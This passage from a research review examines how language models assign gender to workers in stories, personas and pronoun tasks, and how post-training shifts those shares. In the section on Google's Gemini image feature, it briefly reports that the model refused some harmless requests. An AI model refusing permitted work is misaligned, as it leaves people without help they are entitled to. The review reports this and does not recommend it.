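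Kotek and colleagues also compared the models' choices with stereotype ratings from an earlier survey. For "he", the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the BLS data. For "she", the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.46. The comparison also favored the ratings, because the researchers had used them to select the jobs. The results for "he" suggest that the models followed beliefs about jobs more closely than the actual workforce, but 30 jobs is a small sample.

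Models usually drop the stereotype when the sentence makes the worker's gender clear. After Kotek and colleagues added names, as in "John, the nurse, phoned Mary, the doctor", the models matched the pronoun to the right person 97–99% of the time. For *Job Unfair*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models prompts that stated the worker's gender, then read 4,500 of the free-text completions. In English, only 0.33% changed the gender, for example by having a woman aspire to be a "foreman". In Italian, 36.6% did, mostly toward the masculine, and no masculine prompt in either language had its gender changed. The Italian prompts included neutral forms such as "avvocat*" for a lawyer, which the models often handled badly. These figures measure how well a model keeps to the gender it is given, so they cannot be turned into predicted shares.

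### Hints about gender, and "they"

A prompt can also affect the answer by making it obvious that gender is the subject. In their prompts about physical attributes, Gao and Kreiss asked six open models either for the "word" that comes to mind or for the "gendered pronoun". Mentioning gender generally made the models use "he" less and "they" more. In most models, it moved the distribution of "he", "she" and "they" by about 0.6 on the same 0-to-1 scale that Jang and colleagues use.

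If a hint about gender makes a model replace some "he" answers with "they", the result can look like a shift toward women even if "she" becomes no more common. Suppose a model's pronouns are 60% "he", 30% "she" and 10% "they". Women's share of the gendered pronouns is 30 / 90 = 33%. If the hint turns a third of the "he" answers into "they", that share rises to 30 / 70 = 43%.

Döll and colleagues used pronoun tasks that combined such a hint with a forced choice. Gao and Kreiss found that forced choice often exaggerates a model's lean.

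Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, used a more open-ended task. They gave 22 models openings such as "My friend is a doctor", covering 40 male-dominated and 40 female-dominated jobs, and counted the pronouns in the continuations. Claude 4 Sonnet used "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%. A model that gave every job its majority gender would have used "she" about half the time, so the 72% probably reflects a shift toward women. Zephyr, Vicuna and Llama 4 also favoured "she".

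"They" rarely exceeded 10% in any model's text about jobs, and Claude 4 Sonnet almost never used it. "They" was much more common when the opening mentioned a hobby, a personality trait or a favourite colour, at 27–32% for Claude, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.

Shan and colleagues describe the surplus of "she" as overcorrection, but in a different sense from what Kirk and colleagues found in GPT-2. Shan and colleagues' fairness score compares the pronouns with an equal share for each pronoun group, not with labour statistics, so a model that matched the workforce exactly would lose points. Overall averages also don't show how pronoun use varies with the share of women in each job. Shan and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 3 used "he" and "she" about equally, which could mean an even split in every job, or "she" in all the female-dominated jobs and "he" in all the others.

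### Multiple choice, stories and news in 2026

No one seems to have repeated the four tasks of Döll and colleagues on current models. The closest study, *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), compares 12 models across 18 occupations. The models chose a label such as "man" or "woman" from a fixed list, wrote a story, or wrote a news report, in English, French and Chinese.

Feng and colleagues use two scores. The stereotype score is the share of workers with the gender expected for the job minus the share with the other gender. The balance score is the share of women minus the share of men. In English, the stereotype score was 0.5 to 0.8 for the fixed list, 0.1 to 0.4 for stories and about 0 for news. The balance score for news was above 0.6.

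The high scores for the fixed list could reflect the real skew of the jobs. A job in which 85% of workers are women would score 0.7 if the model matched that share exactly. Feng and colleagues did not compare the scores with labour statistics, but if their 18 jobs are about that skewed on average, the fixed-list scores are roughly accurate and the stories understate the skew.

In the news reports, the models shifted strongly toward women and nearly erased the difference between the female and male jobs. Their stereotype score of 0 and balance score of 0.6 work out to about 84% women in the female jobs and 77% in the male ones, if every report reveals a gender. The stereotype score alone could be mistaken for a sign of an even split. The study counts eight of the jobs as female and ten as male, so a model that made every worker a woman would still score close to 0, at (8 − 10) / 18 = −0.11.

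The effect of the task also depended on the language. French stories favoured men, with balance scores below −0.4, while the other two French tasks favoured women. In Chinese the three tasks gave similar results, with stereotype scores from 0.2 to 0.7.

### Stated percentages

A model could correctly answer that 87% of nurses are women and still make every nurse in its stories a woman. Testing for this means asking the model for the percentage and comparing its answer with the share of women in its sampled outputs. No published study appears to have done both with the same model and the same occupations. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) comes close, with multiple-choice questions based on BLS data about which group is over-represented in an occupation, but a model can pick the right group without being able to give the percentage.

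The best evidence so far comes from opinion surveys. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different invented respondents. The average distance from the real results was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when they asked GPT-4o to state the distribution of answers directly. Even on the 25 questions where the stated distributions were least accurate, they were closer to the real results than the single answers were (0.34 against 0.49), so missing information does not fully explain the errors in the single answers.

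The share of women a model states for an occupation probably also differs from the share it produces in other tasks. For a job in which 90% of workers are women, the estimated share of women in GPT-4's outputs ranges from 50% to 94%, depending on the task, so any single figure it stated would differ from most of these results. More recent models may show the same gap. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) found that 77–100% of the American CEOs invented by six frontier models were women, compared with 33% of real chief executives in the BLS data. At least one of the six could probably give a figure near 33% if asked, but the study does not report asking them.

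Training may be able to narrow the gap. Jang and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for a whole group of answers instead of one at a time, since rewarding only the single best answer encourages the model to repeat it. *Sample What You Say* (2026) develops this kind of training to bring a model's outputs closer to a distribution stated in the prompt. A user who asked for 87% of nurses to be women could then get that share even across separate conversations. But most people who ask for a story about a nurse don't state a percentage, so the model would still need another source for one.

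## The gender of workers in personas and stories written by chat models

When asked to invent a worker, with no gender or percentage specified, a chat model usually repeats the same gender for a given occupation. Van der Linden and colleagues ran the largest test of this, using GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. They report over 1.5 million profiles, but the numbers they state per occupation add up to about 1.27 million.

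Each request consisted of "Generate a profile for:", a job title and "in the United States". The model had to fill in a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. The researchers did not ask for balance. They compared the results with 2023 BLS data.

### One gender per occupation

DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker in their median occupation the same gender. The more common gender made up 99% of profiles in GPT-4's median occupation and 89% in Gemini's. More than 90% of workers had the same gender in 31 of GPT-4's 41 occupations and 20 of Gemini's.

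Real occupations are much more mixed by gender than those in the models' output. Van der Linden and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is 0 for a job with only one gender and 1 for an even split. The BLS data average 0.66, the entropy of a job split 83 to 17. Gemini averaged 0.45 (about 91 to 9), GPT-4 0.30 (95 to 5) and Mistral 0.15 (98 to 2).

The researchers left GPT-4's temperature at its default of 1, so its lopsided results must come from the model's own probabilities, not from a low temperature.

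Modal output exaggerates the skew of occupations even if the model knows the true shares. Suppose a model has learned them perfectly but always writes about the likelier gender:

| Observed share of women | Predicted share | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | −3 points |
| 45% | 0% | −45 points |
| 55% | 100% | +45 points |
| 88% | 100% | +12 points |

The errors are small for mechanics and nurses but very large for occupations near gender parity. Two occupations with 45% and 55% women have nearly the same gender mix in the workforce, but the models write one as all male and the other as all female. A study of only male- and female-dominated jobs would therefore miss most of the error.

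On a graph of predicted against observed shares, this rule produces a step at 50%. A model that strongly favors the likelier gender without always choosing it produces a steep S-shaped curve, and van der Linden and colleagues report such curves for all four models. The logistic regression they used always produces an S shape, so the steepness, measured by the regression coefficient, is more informative. A model that matched the observed shares exactly would have a coefficient of roughly 5. In an ordinary fit, the coefficients are about 10 for GPT-4 and Mistral, 11.5 for DeepSeek and 4.7 for Gemini.

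Gemini's curve is flatter partly because the model portrayed several mostly male occupations as mostly female, so its figure is not the accurate match it appears to be.

### Reversed majorities

Four models and 41 occupations give 164 cases in which to compare the model's majority gender with the workforce's. The two differed in 27 cases (16%). In 20 of these, the model wrote mostly women for an occupation that is mostly men, and in the other seven the reverse was true.

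Chefs are the clearest example. Women are 23% of chefs in the BLS data, but they were 59% to 100% of the chefs written by the four models. Three of the four models also made most chemists and doctors women, although women are 36% of real chemists and 46% of real doctors. Gemini produced ten of the 27 reversals. Women were 85% of its software developers, compared with 20% in the BLS data, and 78% of its engineers, compared with 15%.

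The count of 20 reversals toward women against seven toward men is weaker evidence of a lean toward women than it seems. Men are the majority in more than half of the 41 occupations, so there were more male majorities to reverse. If two thirds of the occupations were mostly male, a model that reversed majorities at random would produce about 18 of 27 reversals toward women. The size of Gemini's errors is stronger evidence of a lean toward women than the count.

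Reversing an occupation's majority is a different error from pulling it toward parity. A model that multiplied every occupation's distance from 50% by 0.7 would raise software developers from 20% women to 29%, and shrinking the distance further could never take them past 50%. Gemini's software developers are 85% women, which is further from parity than real software developers are (35 points instead of 30). Its engineers are slightly closer to parity than real engineers (28 points instead of 35), but they are mostly women, while real engineers are mostly men. A measure that used only the distance from 50% would count this reversal as a move toward balance.

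A model that always picks the likelier gender can turn a moderate shift in the odds into a complete reversal. If it first triples the odds of a woman in every job, the threshold for choosing a woman falls from 50% women to 25%, so it portrays a job with 26% women as all female and one with 24% as all male. To portray all chefs as women, a model would have to multiply the odds by at least 3.3, compared with 4 for software developers and 5.7 for engineers.

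Under such a rule, the most male-dominated jobs would lose the few women they have, while slightly less male-dominated jobs would gain many. The profiles show something similar. Van der Linden and colleagues found the largest excess of women among engineers, software developers, authors and biologists, and the largest excess of men among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians. Job status may also matter, because the first group is professional and the second manual.

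### Why the pooled result points toward men

One of the study's main figures seems to contradict this. When van der Linden and colleagues pooled the four models, the models under-predicted women by 6.1 percentage points in the median occupation, which is about 36% women. Separately, GPT-4 over-predicted women there by 10.7 points, DeepSeek by 9.1 and Mistral by 6.9, while Gemini under-predicted them by 7.6. These four figures average +4.8 points, so the pooled figure is not their average.

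The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but its method suggests a likely reason. An occupation with 36% women is mostly male, so exaggerating its skew is enough to lower the predicted share of women. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5, with no general shift toward either gender, turns 36% into 30%, almost exactly the pooled result.

The other reason is the choice of regression. The published shifts come from a robust regression, which gives less weight to unusual occupations. Occupations with reversed majorities are unusual, and most of them were reversed toward women, so this method may discount some of the largest shifts toward women. The paper's appendix also gives coefficients from an ordinary regression, and these make it possible to compare the two methods at any observed share:

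| Model | Observed 36%, robust | Observed 36%, ordinary | Observed 50%, robust | Observed 50%, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47% | 47% | 88% | 78% |
| DeepSeek | 45% | 46% | 97% | 81% |
| Mistral | 43% | 46% | 92% | 77% |
| Gemini | 28% | 37% | 51% | 53% |
| Pooled | 30% | not published | 73% | not published |

Gemini's shift toward men disappears in the ordinary regression, which predicts 37% women for a job that has 36%. The pooled curve also goes from below the observed share at 36% women to well above it at 50%, where it predicts 73%.

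The last two columns, at parity, are the better guide to a general shift. They show GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral shifting strongly toward women, while Gemini hardly shifts apart from its reversals. The shifts at 36% are less certain because, in the ordinary regression, none of the four differs from the observed share by as much as two standard errors.

### More women, in much the same order

Stories show a clearer shift toward women than profiles do. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for the opening of a story about a worker in each of 106 occupations. The models included GPT-4o, several versions of Gemini and some small open models. Each model wrote 75 stories per occupation, each in a separate conversation. The prompt asked for the main character's full name, and a program inferred the gender from it. The program's labels matched human labels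 in 98.8% of the 3,000 stories checked.

Women were typically between 65% and just over 80% of a model's characters. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 of the 106 occupations, and men in only five. All ten models produced a smaller share of men than the BLS data, by an average of 14 to 29 percentage points per occupation. Some jobs that are close to parity or slightly male in reality, such as lawyer, had mostly female characters.

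Because these averages don't show how the shift varied between the most male and most female jobs, Chen and colleagues also compared the order of the occupations with rankings from BLS data and from stereotype ratings published in 2003. For every model, the order was closer to the ratings. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.65 with the ratings and 0.56 with the BLS data, so about 82% of pairs of occupations were in the same order as in the ratings and about 78% as in the BLS data.

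That is a small difference, and part of it may come from the matching. For example, the ratings distinguish "writer" from "author", but BLS has a single category for both. Coarser categories make the BLS ranking less precise, so a model could correlate less well with it even if it had learned nothing from stereotypes. The evidence is stronger that the models raised the share of women while largely keeping the order of jobs. GPT-2 also kept much of the real order, but it brought the shares of women in the most male and most female jobs closer together.

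ChatGPT's stories already had a surplus of women in early 2024. For *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, Spillner (2024) had it write 2,102 stories about a day in the life of a worker, with equal numbers of prompts for stereotypically male and female jobs. The main character was a woman in 66% of the stories. Almost every character in a typically female job was a woman. Characters in some typically male jobs, such as doctor, were also mostly women, while some blue-collar jobs stayed male. Van der Linden and colleagues found the same division between professional and manual work two years later with different models.

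### Nurses, secretaries, mechanics and drivers

Van der Linden and colleagues report that these newer models predicted too many women among nurses and too few among truck drivers. The excess among nurses was smaller than among engineers, because a share that starts near 88% can't rise much further. Kirk and colleagues found the opposite errors in GPT-2 for nurses and taxi drivers, though taxi and truck driving are different occupations.

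The best figures for secretaries and mechanics come from stories that OLMo 3 wrote for Gadhia and colleagues. The share of women in the stories was above the BLS figure for all but the most male-dominated of the 15 occupations. Secretaries had the highest odds of being women, 8.2 times those of artists, the reference occupation. The ratio was 7.4 for nurses, 0.016 for mechanics and 0.006 for carpenters. These estimates combine results from the base model and its three post-trained versions.

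In the model's stories, the odds that a worker was a woman were about 460 times as high for nurses as for mechanics, compared with about 375 times in the 2025 BLS data. For secretaries, the odds were about 510 times as high as for mechanics in the stories and 620 times in the BLS data. The story estimate for mechanics is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so both of the stories' ratios are compatible with the real gaps.

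OLMo 3 therefore does not clearly compress the gender differences between these occupations. It exaggerated the gap between nurses and carpenters, with a ratio of about 1,200 instead of roughly 190 (using the 2023 figure for carpenters). But the 15 occupations are not a neutral sample, because Gadhia and colleagues deliberately included some that are mostly male in the workforce but mostly female in the base model's stories.

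The surplus of women also appears in comparisons with data from outside the United States. Gadhia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Timoleon that compared proprietary and open models with Swiss labour statistics and found a skew toward women when the prompt did not specify gender.

All the models in these audits are at least a year old. The chief executives that Zheng and colleagues collected from newer models were mostly women, which suggests that the shift toward women has continued. But evidence from one occupation can't show whether the shift extends to nurses and mechanics.

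### Fewer women in Chinese

DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 lean toward men when choosing between the Chinese characters for "he" and "she". In a test of 72 occupations, each model completed 20 workplace sentences 1,000 times per occupation. Women average 46.6% of workers in these occupations in the Chinese census, but 40.6% in DeepSeek's answers and 44.3% in Qwen's. For an occupation that is half women, the fitted curves predict 48% women in DeepSeek's answers and 43% in Qwen's.

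Some of Qwen's answers also exaggerate the skew. Accountants rise from 73% women in the census to 92%, while cooks of Chinese food fall from 34% to 18%. The pattern changes at the extremes:

| | Census | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 4 female-dominated occupations | 88% | 77% | 72% |
| Average of the 10 male-dominated occupations | 14% | 12% | 12% |
| Nursing staff | 93% | 77% | 65% |
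| Mechanical equipment maintenance workers | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Transport machinery operators | 6% | 7% | 3% |

By these averages, both models predict too few women at both ends. This is a shift toward men rather than the over-correction found in GPT-2, although Qwen's predictions for maintenance workers move toward parity.

The task may account for part of the shift. Written Chinese traditionally uses the character for "he" when a person's gender is unknown, much as Spanish and French use masculine job titles. The newer DeepSeek V3.1 shifted toward women in the English profiles, so the direction of the shift isn't fixed for one company's models.

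### Male protagonists in scripts

Men also outnumber women when models write for film, video and podcasts. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* had eight models, including GPT-5.1, write media content about a person from the United States, India, Kenya or Nigeria who was doing one of 12 jobs or ten household tasks. Averaged over the five general-purpose models, the protagonists were 66% male. When the same models were asked directly who usually does each job or task, their answers averaged 44% male.

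The two percentages are only roughly comparable. The researchers converted direct answers such as "most often men" into percentages, in this case 75% male. They counted content with no clear male or female protagonist as 50% male, which pulls the 66% toward parity. Even so, the change was sometimes very large, as with cooking, which went from 16% male in the direct answers to 79% male in the media content.

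The size of the shift toward men depended heavily on the language of the prompts. In English, the shift was small and statistically uncertain for India, Kenya and Nigeria. It was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but there was no such increase in Hausa. The surplus of women in English-language stories may therefore not extend to other languages.

The researchers attribute the conflict with Chen and colleagues to differences in roles, nationalities, languages and methods of identifying gender. They cite van der Linden and colleagues once as evidence of an excess of women and once as evidence of a shift toward men. Either reading is possible because that paper reports contradictory shifts.

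They also tried to remove the male skew by adding an instruction to the prompt. Asking for balanced representation, or telling the model not to default to a male protagonist, made seven of the eight models overshoot toward women. GPT-5.1's correlation with people's views of who does each role fell from 0.45 to −0.22 with the first instruction and −0.09 with the second. A negative correlation means that roles people associate with women tended to get fewer women than other roles. This is closer to a reversal than to compression toward parity, which would have kept the roles in order. Asking the models to match the country's actual demographics avoided the overshoot but did not reliably bring the protagonists closer to people's views.

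## How post-training changes the predicted share of women

Chen and colleagues think post-training likely causes the surplus of women in chat models' stories. To test this, they compared GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with GPT-2 XL, a base model. Men were the protagonists in 82% of GPT-2 XL's stories, whereas the two newer models wrote mostly about women.

The difference is large, but post-training is only one of the things that changed between these models. GPT-2 XL came out in 2019 and GPT-4o in 2024. The newer model is almost certainly much larger, and it was trained on more recent text. The task may also have differed, because a base model continues a prompt instead of following it. Chen and colleagues do not explain whether they reworded their prompt for GPT-2 XL.

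The 82% doesn't contradict the pull toward parity that Kirk and colleagues found in the smallest GPT-2. Their prompts supplied equal numbers of women and men, so the model never had to predict a gender. When GPT-2 XL had to predict one, it mostly predicted men, as one would expect if its training text mentioned too few women. GPT-2 had no post-training, so post-training can't explain either result. At most, it could explain why later models shift toward women.

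*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 22 gender biases in how six chat models judged candidates, all favouring women. The paper lists over-correction in post-training as a hypothesis without direct evidence. It adds that a clean test could compare a base model with a post-trained version that shares the rest of its training data. Researchers could instead vary the occupation to see whether models favour women as engineers as well as nurses.

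The OLMo models come close to such matched versions because their developer releases a copy after each stage of training. Two studies have used them. Both found that post-training raises the predicted share of women, but their results for the base model differ.

### OLMo 7B, from too few women to too many

Thaler and colleagues compared the base OLMo 7B model, a version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and a version after both SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO). The models wrote over 3 million texts about 220 occupations, in response to 23 prompts at four sampling settings. A text counted only if all its gendered words referred to the same gender.

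The base model's predicted share of women was, on average, 8.5 percentage points lower than the share in Dolma, its training text. The predicted share was 10.5 points higher than Dolma's after SFT and 27.1 points higher after DPO. Women's average share in Dolma was probably between 25% and 30%, so the predicted share would be very roughly 19% for the base model, 38% after SFT and 55% after DPO. Compared with BLS data, the base model under-represented women in most occupations, the SFT version was more balanced, and the DPO version over-represented them in most.

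The average distance between the predicted share of women and an even split fell from 35 points to 21 after SFT. It then rose to 25 after DPO, which pushed the predicted share past 50% in many occupations.

The increase was uneven. Thaler and colleagues report each sector's change from Dolma and its distance from an even split, which together give rough shares of women:

| Sector | Base model | After DPO | Odds of a woman multiplied by |
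|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 6–7% | 23–27% | about 5 |
| Architecture and engineering | 12% | 70% | about 17 |
| Computers and mathematics | 12–13% | 65–68% | 13–14 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 28–30% | 78–81% | 9–10 |
| Administrative support | 37–38% | 78–81% | 6–7 |

Post-training raised the odds of predicting a woman in all five sectors, so it shifted predictions toward women rather than toward parity. The gap in the predicted share of women between construction and administrative support widened from about 31 percentage points to more than 50. Engineering and computing changed most, which fits the later finding by van der Linden and colleagues that chat models raise the predicted share of women more in professional jobs than in manual ones.

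Part of the jump between the base model and the SFT version may come from the different prompts. The base model continued openings such as "The [occupation] works", while the two post-trained versions answered requests to describe a person in the job. Those two versions received the same prompts, so the increase of about 17 points between them is clearer evidence, and it suggests that preference training itself raised the share of women.

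### OLMo 3 at four stages

Gadhia and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Across 15 occupations, they estimated how much the odds of predicting a woman were multiplied after each stage, compared with the base model, holding occupation, education and temperature fixed. The last two columns below apply their estimates to hypothetical occupations for which the base model predicts 10% and 50% women.

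| Version | Odds ratio | 95% interval | From 10% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 | 20% | 70% |
| After DPO | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 | 24% | 73% |
| After RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 | 26% | 76% |

All three versions clearly wrote about more women than the base model did. The steady rise from one stage to the next is less certain, because the intervals overlap heavily. In these estimates, SFT accounts for most of the increase, and DPO adds a factor of only about 1.2. In OLMo 7B, by the rough averages above, SFT multiplied the odds by about 2.6 and DPO by another 2.0. DPO seems to have mattered much more in that older model.

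In all but the most male-dominated occupations, the predicted share of women rose further above the BLS figures with each stage of post-training. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that post-training raises the predicted share of women across occupations, but that the base model's occupational stereotypes persist.

Their regression can't test whether the differences between occupations persist, because it applies the same change in odds to every occupation and so would miss a modest narrowing. The researchers' chart of each occupation is better evidence that the differences persist, since the jobs at the male end stay there after every stage.

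### Two base models that disagree

In a preliminary test, OLMo 3's base model wrote about a larger share of women than in the BLS data for nearly all of the 84 occupations. OLMo 7B's base model wrote about too few women in most occupations. Post-training therefore reversed a shift toward men in the older model but enlarged an existing shift toward women in the newer one. If the OLMo 3 result is typical of recent base models, post-training can't be the only source of the surplus of women.

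Differences in the prompts are one possible reason for the disagreement. Thaler and colleagues gave their base model a few words to continue. The OLMo 3 base model received a long description of the narrative to come, including a promise to "fill in any missing details (for example: name, gender, ethnicity)". Gao and Kreiss found that mentioning gender makes models use "he" less, and this wording could have a similar effect. The description also reads like a request to a chatbot, and a base model may continue it with a chatbot-style answer if its training data included such exchanges from the web.

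In the OLMo 3 study, the later versions received almost the same prompt as the base model, rephrased as an instruction, so changes in wording are less likely than in the OLMo 7B study to explain the difference between the base model and the SFT version.

The two studies also measured gender differently. Thaler and colleagues discarded any text that contained both male and female words, so a profile of a nurse who mentions her husband would not count. If texts about women mention men more often than texts about men mention women, this rule lowers the measured share of women. But Thaler and colleagues found a surplus of women after DPO using the same rule, so it probably isn't the main reason for the shortage in the base model. Gadhia and colleagues did not report their classifier's error rates for women and men separately, so their measured share of women could be slightly too high or too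 low.

The third possible reason is the training text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's technical report on the newer model, describes a "midtraining" stage before the base model's release. This stage uses about 100 billion tokens, more than half of which the report labels as synthetic. Most of the synthetic text is mathematics, code and quiz-style questions, with few obvious places for stories about workers. But 1.1 billion tokens come from Tülu 3, a collection of instructions and answers the institute had assembled for post-training an earlier model. Another 5 billion come from Flan, a collection of language tasks written as instructions.

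OLMo 3's base model has therefore already been trained on some post-training material. Comparing it with the SFT version could understate the total effect of such material, because the base model would already show part of it. Newer web pages may also contain more text written by chatbots that favour women. Neither study tested these possibilities.

The base version of Llama 3 8B behaves more like the older OLMo. *SPAGBias* (2026) tested how the model associates women and men with places, and found a strong preference for men in every kind of space. The instruction-tuned version shifted toward women in some of them. The test covered places rather than occupations, but it suggests that not all recent models shift toward women before post-training.

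Running both sets of prompts on both OLMo base models would show how much the wording matters. Running them on a copy of OLMo 3 from before midtraining would show whether midtraining raised the share of women.

### What the tuning data can explain

If SFT teaches a model to imitate example answers, the share of women in those answers should affect the share in its output. Thaler and colleagues found that 61% of the gendered words that appeared with occupations in OLMo 7B's SFT data were male and 39% were female. The female share is close to the share of women in the SFT version's output, which was very roughly 38%. This may be a coincidence, but the SFT data were at least more balanced than Dolma, so imitation could have raised the share of women, though not above half.

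The data for OLMo 3 are harder to interpret. Gadhia and colleagues counted 2.41 million female words and 2.24 million male ones, a surplus of 7.7%. They argue that this surplus is too small to explain why the odds more than doubled, especially since most of the occupations in the data were associated with men.

However, a total word count can hide a strong pattern in a small part of the data. Suppose that 1% of the 2.15 million answers are stories about workers, that 80% of those stories are about women, and that each has ten gendered words. If the rest of the data is balanced, the overall surplus of female words is only about 6%. A model could still learn from these stories to write about women when asked for a story about a worker.

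A more serious problem with the count of occupations is that the researchers' program used only the user's messages to classify workers as women or men. SFT usually trains a model on the answers instead, and those could mention mostly women even if the user's messages mention mostly men.

Those answers often come from other chat models. *Olmo 3* reports that the developers replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 favours women in stories as GPT-4o does, OLMo 3 could have learned to do so from those answers. The developers also started this round of SFT from a version of OLMo 3 already fine-tuned on reasoning examples. The version in the table has therefore been through two rounds of SFT, and Gadhia and colleagues examined the data for only the second.

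Preference training, by contrast, can push the predicted share of women past the share in any of its data. In the data for OLMo 7B's DPO stage, Thaler and colleagues found more male words than female ones, with an average imbalance of 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. They suggest that this difference pushed the model away from stereotypical answers.

The mathematics of DPO shows how so small a contrast could matter. DPO makes accepted answers more likely relative to rejected ones. If a woman and a man are the only difference between two answers, the ideal result is:

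new odds of a woman = old odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

The preference odds describe how often the answer about a woman is preferred. The setting β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, and a lower β lets the model move further from it.

If the imbalance is the gap between men's and women's shares, women account for 43.6% of the gendered words in accepted answers and 39.8% in rejected ones. If whole answers have the same proportions and are paired at random, then when an answer about a woman is paired with one about a man, the answer about the woman is accepted 54% of the time, or at odds of about 1.17. With β at 0.1, a common choice, the formula multiplies the odds of a woman by nearly five. Real training can stop well short of that, and the increase in OLMo 7B was roughly a factor of two. Even so, a slight preference for answers about women could be enough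 to produce an increase of that size, although most of the accepted answers are about men.

OLMo 3's developers built many of the DPO pairs by accepting an answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and rejecting one from a much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged the answers. If the larger Qwen model writes about women more often than the smaller one, DPO would raise the share of women in OLMo 3 without anyone selecting for gender. Researchers could check this by counting women and men in the accepted and rejected stories.

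### Deliberate correction and side effects

Chen and colleagues say that a surplus of women after post-training could come from deliberate efforts to reduce bias or from unplanned effects of training. They can't tell from their comparison which it was, so the surplus doesn't show that developers wanted it.

Google has documented a deliberate correction that went wrong, though it concerned images. In February 2024 the company paused the Gemini app's generation of images of people, which it had launched three weeks earlier. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show "a range of people", because someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want to see only one ethnicity. Google had not allowed for requests that should not produce a range, such as those about particular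 historical settings. As a result, Raghavan wrote, the model would "overcompensate in some cases". It had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

Google made the correction intentionally but did not intend it to apply so widely. Raghavan mentioned ethnicity and "any other characteristic", but did not single out gender or occupations. His explanation is therefore not evidence that Google tuned its text models to write about more women, and it does not establish a link to the mostly female engineers that van der Linden and colleagues later found in Gemini 2.5's profiles.

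Developers' statements about text give less evidence of deliberate correction. *Olmo 3* explains its choice of instruction and preference data by benchmark scores, shorter answers and general usability, not gender balance. About 5% of the SFT prompts come from safety collections, and some of these may deal with stereotypes, but training a model to refuse sexist requests is different from training it to portray more engineers as women.

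Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied occupational gender in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), another form of preference training, by having them fill in a missing pronoun in sentences about 60 occupations. Without special instructions, the correlation between the probability of a female pronoun and the BLS share of women in each occupation was about 0.6. When the prompt stated the share to aim for, the largest model came close to a perfect correlation. When the prompt asked it to avoid stereotypes and to reason first, it mostly used neutral pronouns and the correlation fell to about zero. The researchers took no position on which result was better.

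More RLHF training had no clear effect on these correlations. That doesn't rule out a shift toward women, because a correlation stays the same if every share rises by the same amount. The training also tended to make the models put all their probability on either the female or the male pronoun. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the general loss of variety that long RLHF training causes. Such a loss could make a model that leans slightly toward women choose the female pronoun almost every time, even if no training example favoured women.

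The same study found clearer overshooting in a test about race. The researchers asked the largest model whether a law professor should admit a student to a class, and told it not to let race or gender affect the answer. After 50 steps of RLHF, the model was about 15 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. After about 600 steps the difference had disappeared, and after 1,000 the model was about 10 points more likely to recommend the Black student. Without the instruction, more training reduced the gap but never closed it. Overshooting here required both the training and the instruction, and most prompts for stories about workers contain no such instruction.

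Preference training does not always favour women either. Many developers use a reward model, which scores answers so that the language model can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), six of 16 reward models leaned toward men on a test of pronouns and occupations, four toward women, and six showed no clear lean. The study concludes that the direction depends largely on the individual training run. That makes it harder to explain why so many chat models favour women in English stories, unless their developers share something else, such as training answers generated by the same few models.

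The shift doesn't extend to every kind of character. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) collected 23,800 stories about animals from six models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and a version of OLMo. The main character was female in only 2.2% of the stories and male in about 41%. The rest gave no gender or used words such as "it". OLMo wrote nine stories about female animals. If post-training made "she" more likely everywhere, we would expect more female animals. The models seem to have learned something narrower, about people or perhaps about people at work. A small set of influential training examples would explain this better than a general preference for female words, but confirming that would require retraining a model without them.

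## Whether parity or the observed share is the right target

Suppose a model makes 81.5% of its nurses women, while the observed share is 88%. The gap of 6.5 percentage points is GPT-2's average error in female-dominated jobs. This model over-corrects if the target is the observed share, but corrects far too little if the target is parity. It also exaggerates the skew compared with what people believe, because the line Gygax and colleagues fitted to survey ratings implies that people would estimate about 71% women for such a job.

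Kirk and colleagues are certain that a language model should not make jobs look more segregated than they are. They are less sure whether it should reflect the real skew or correct for it, and they don't settle the question.

### Arguments for and against four targets

The main argument for the observed share is accuracy. A model that matches it gives a true picture of who does the work, and anyone can check the result against published figures. But van der Linden and colleagues call the BLS data a descriptive baseline, not an ideal. The figures partly reflect past inequities in the labour market, and copying them can make those inequities seem natural. On this view, a model can match the BLS data and still be unfair, or depart from them without causing harm. The figures can serve as a reference point, as they do for Gadhia and colleagues, but they can't establish what share of fictional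 nurses should be women.

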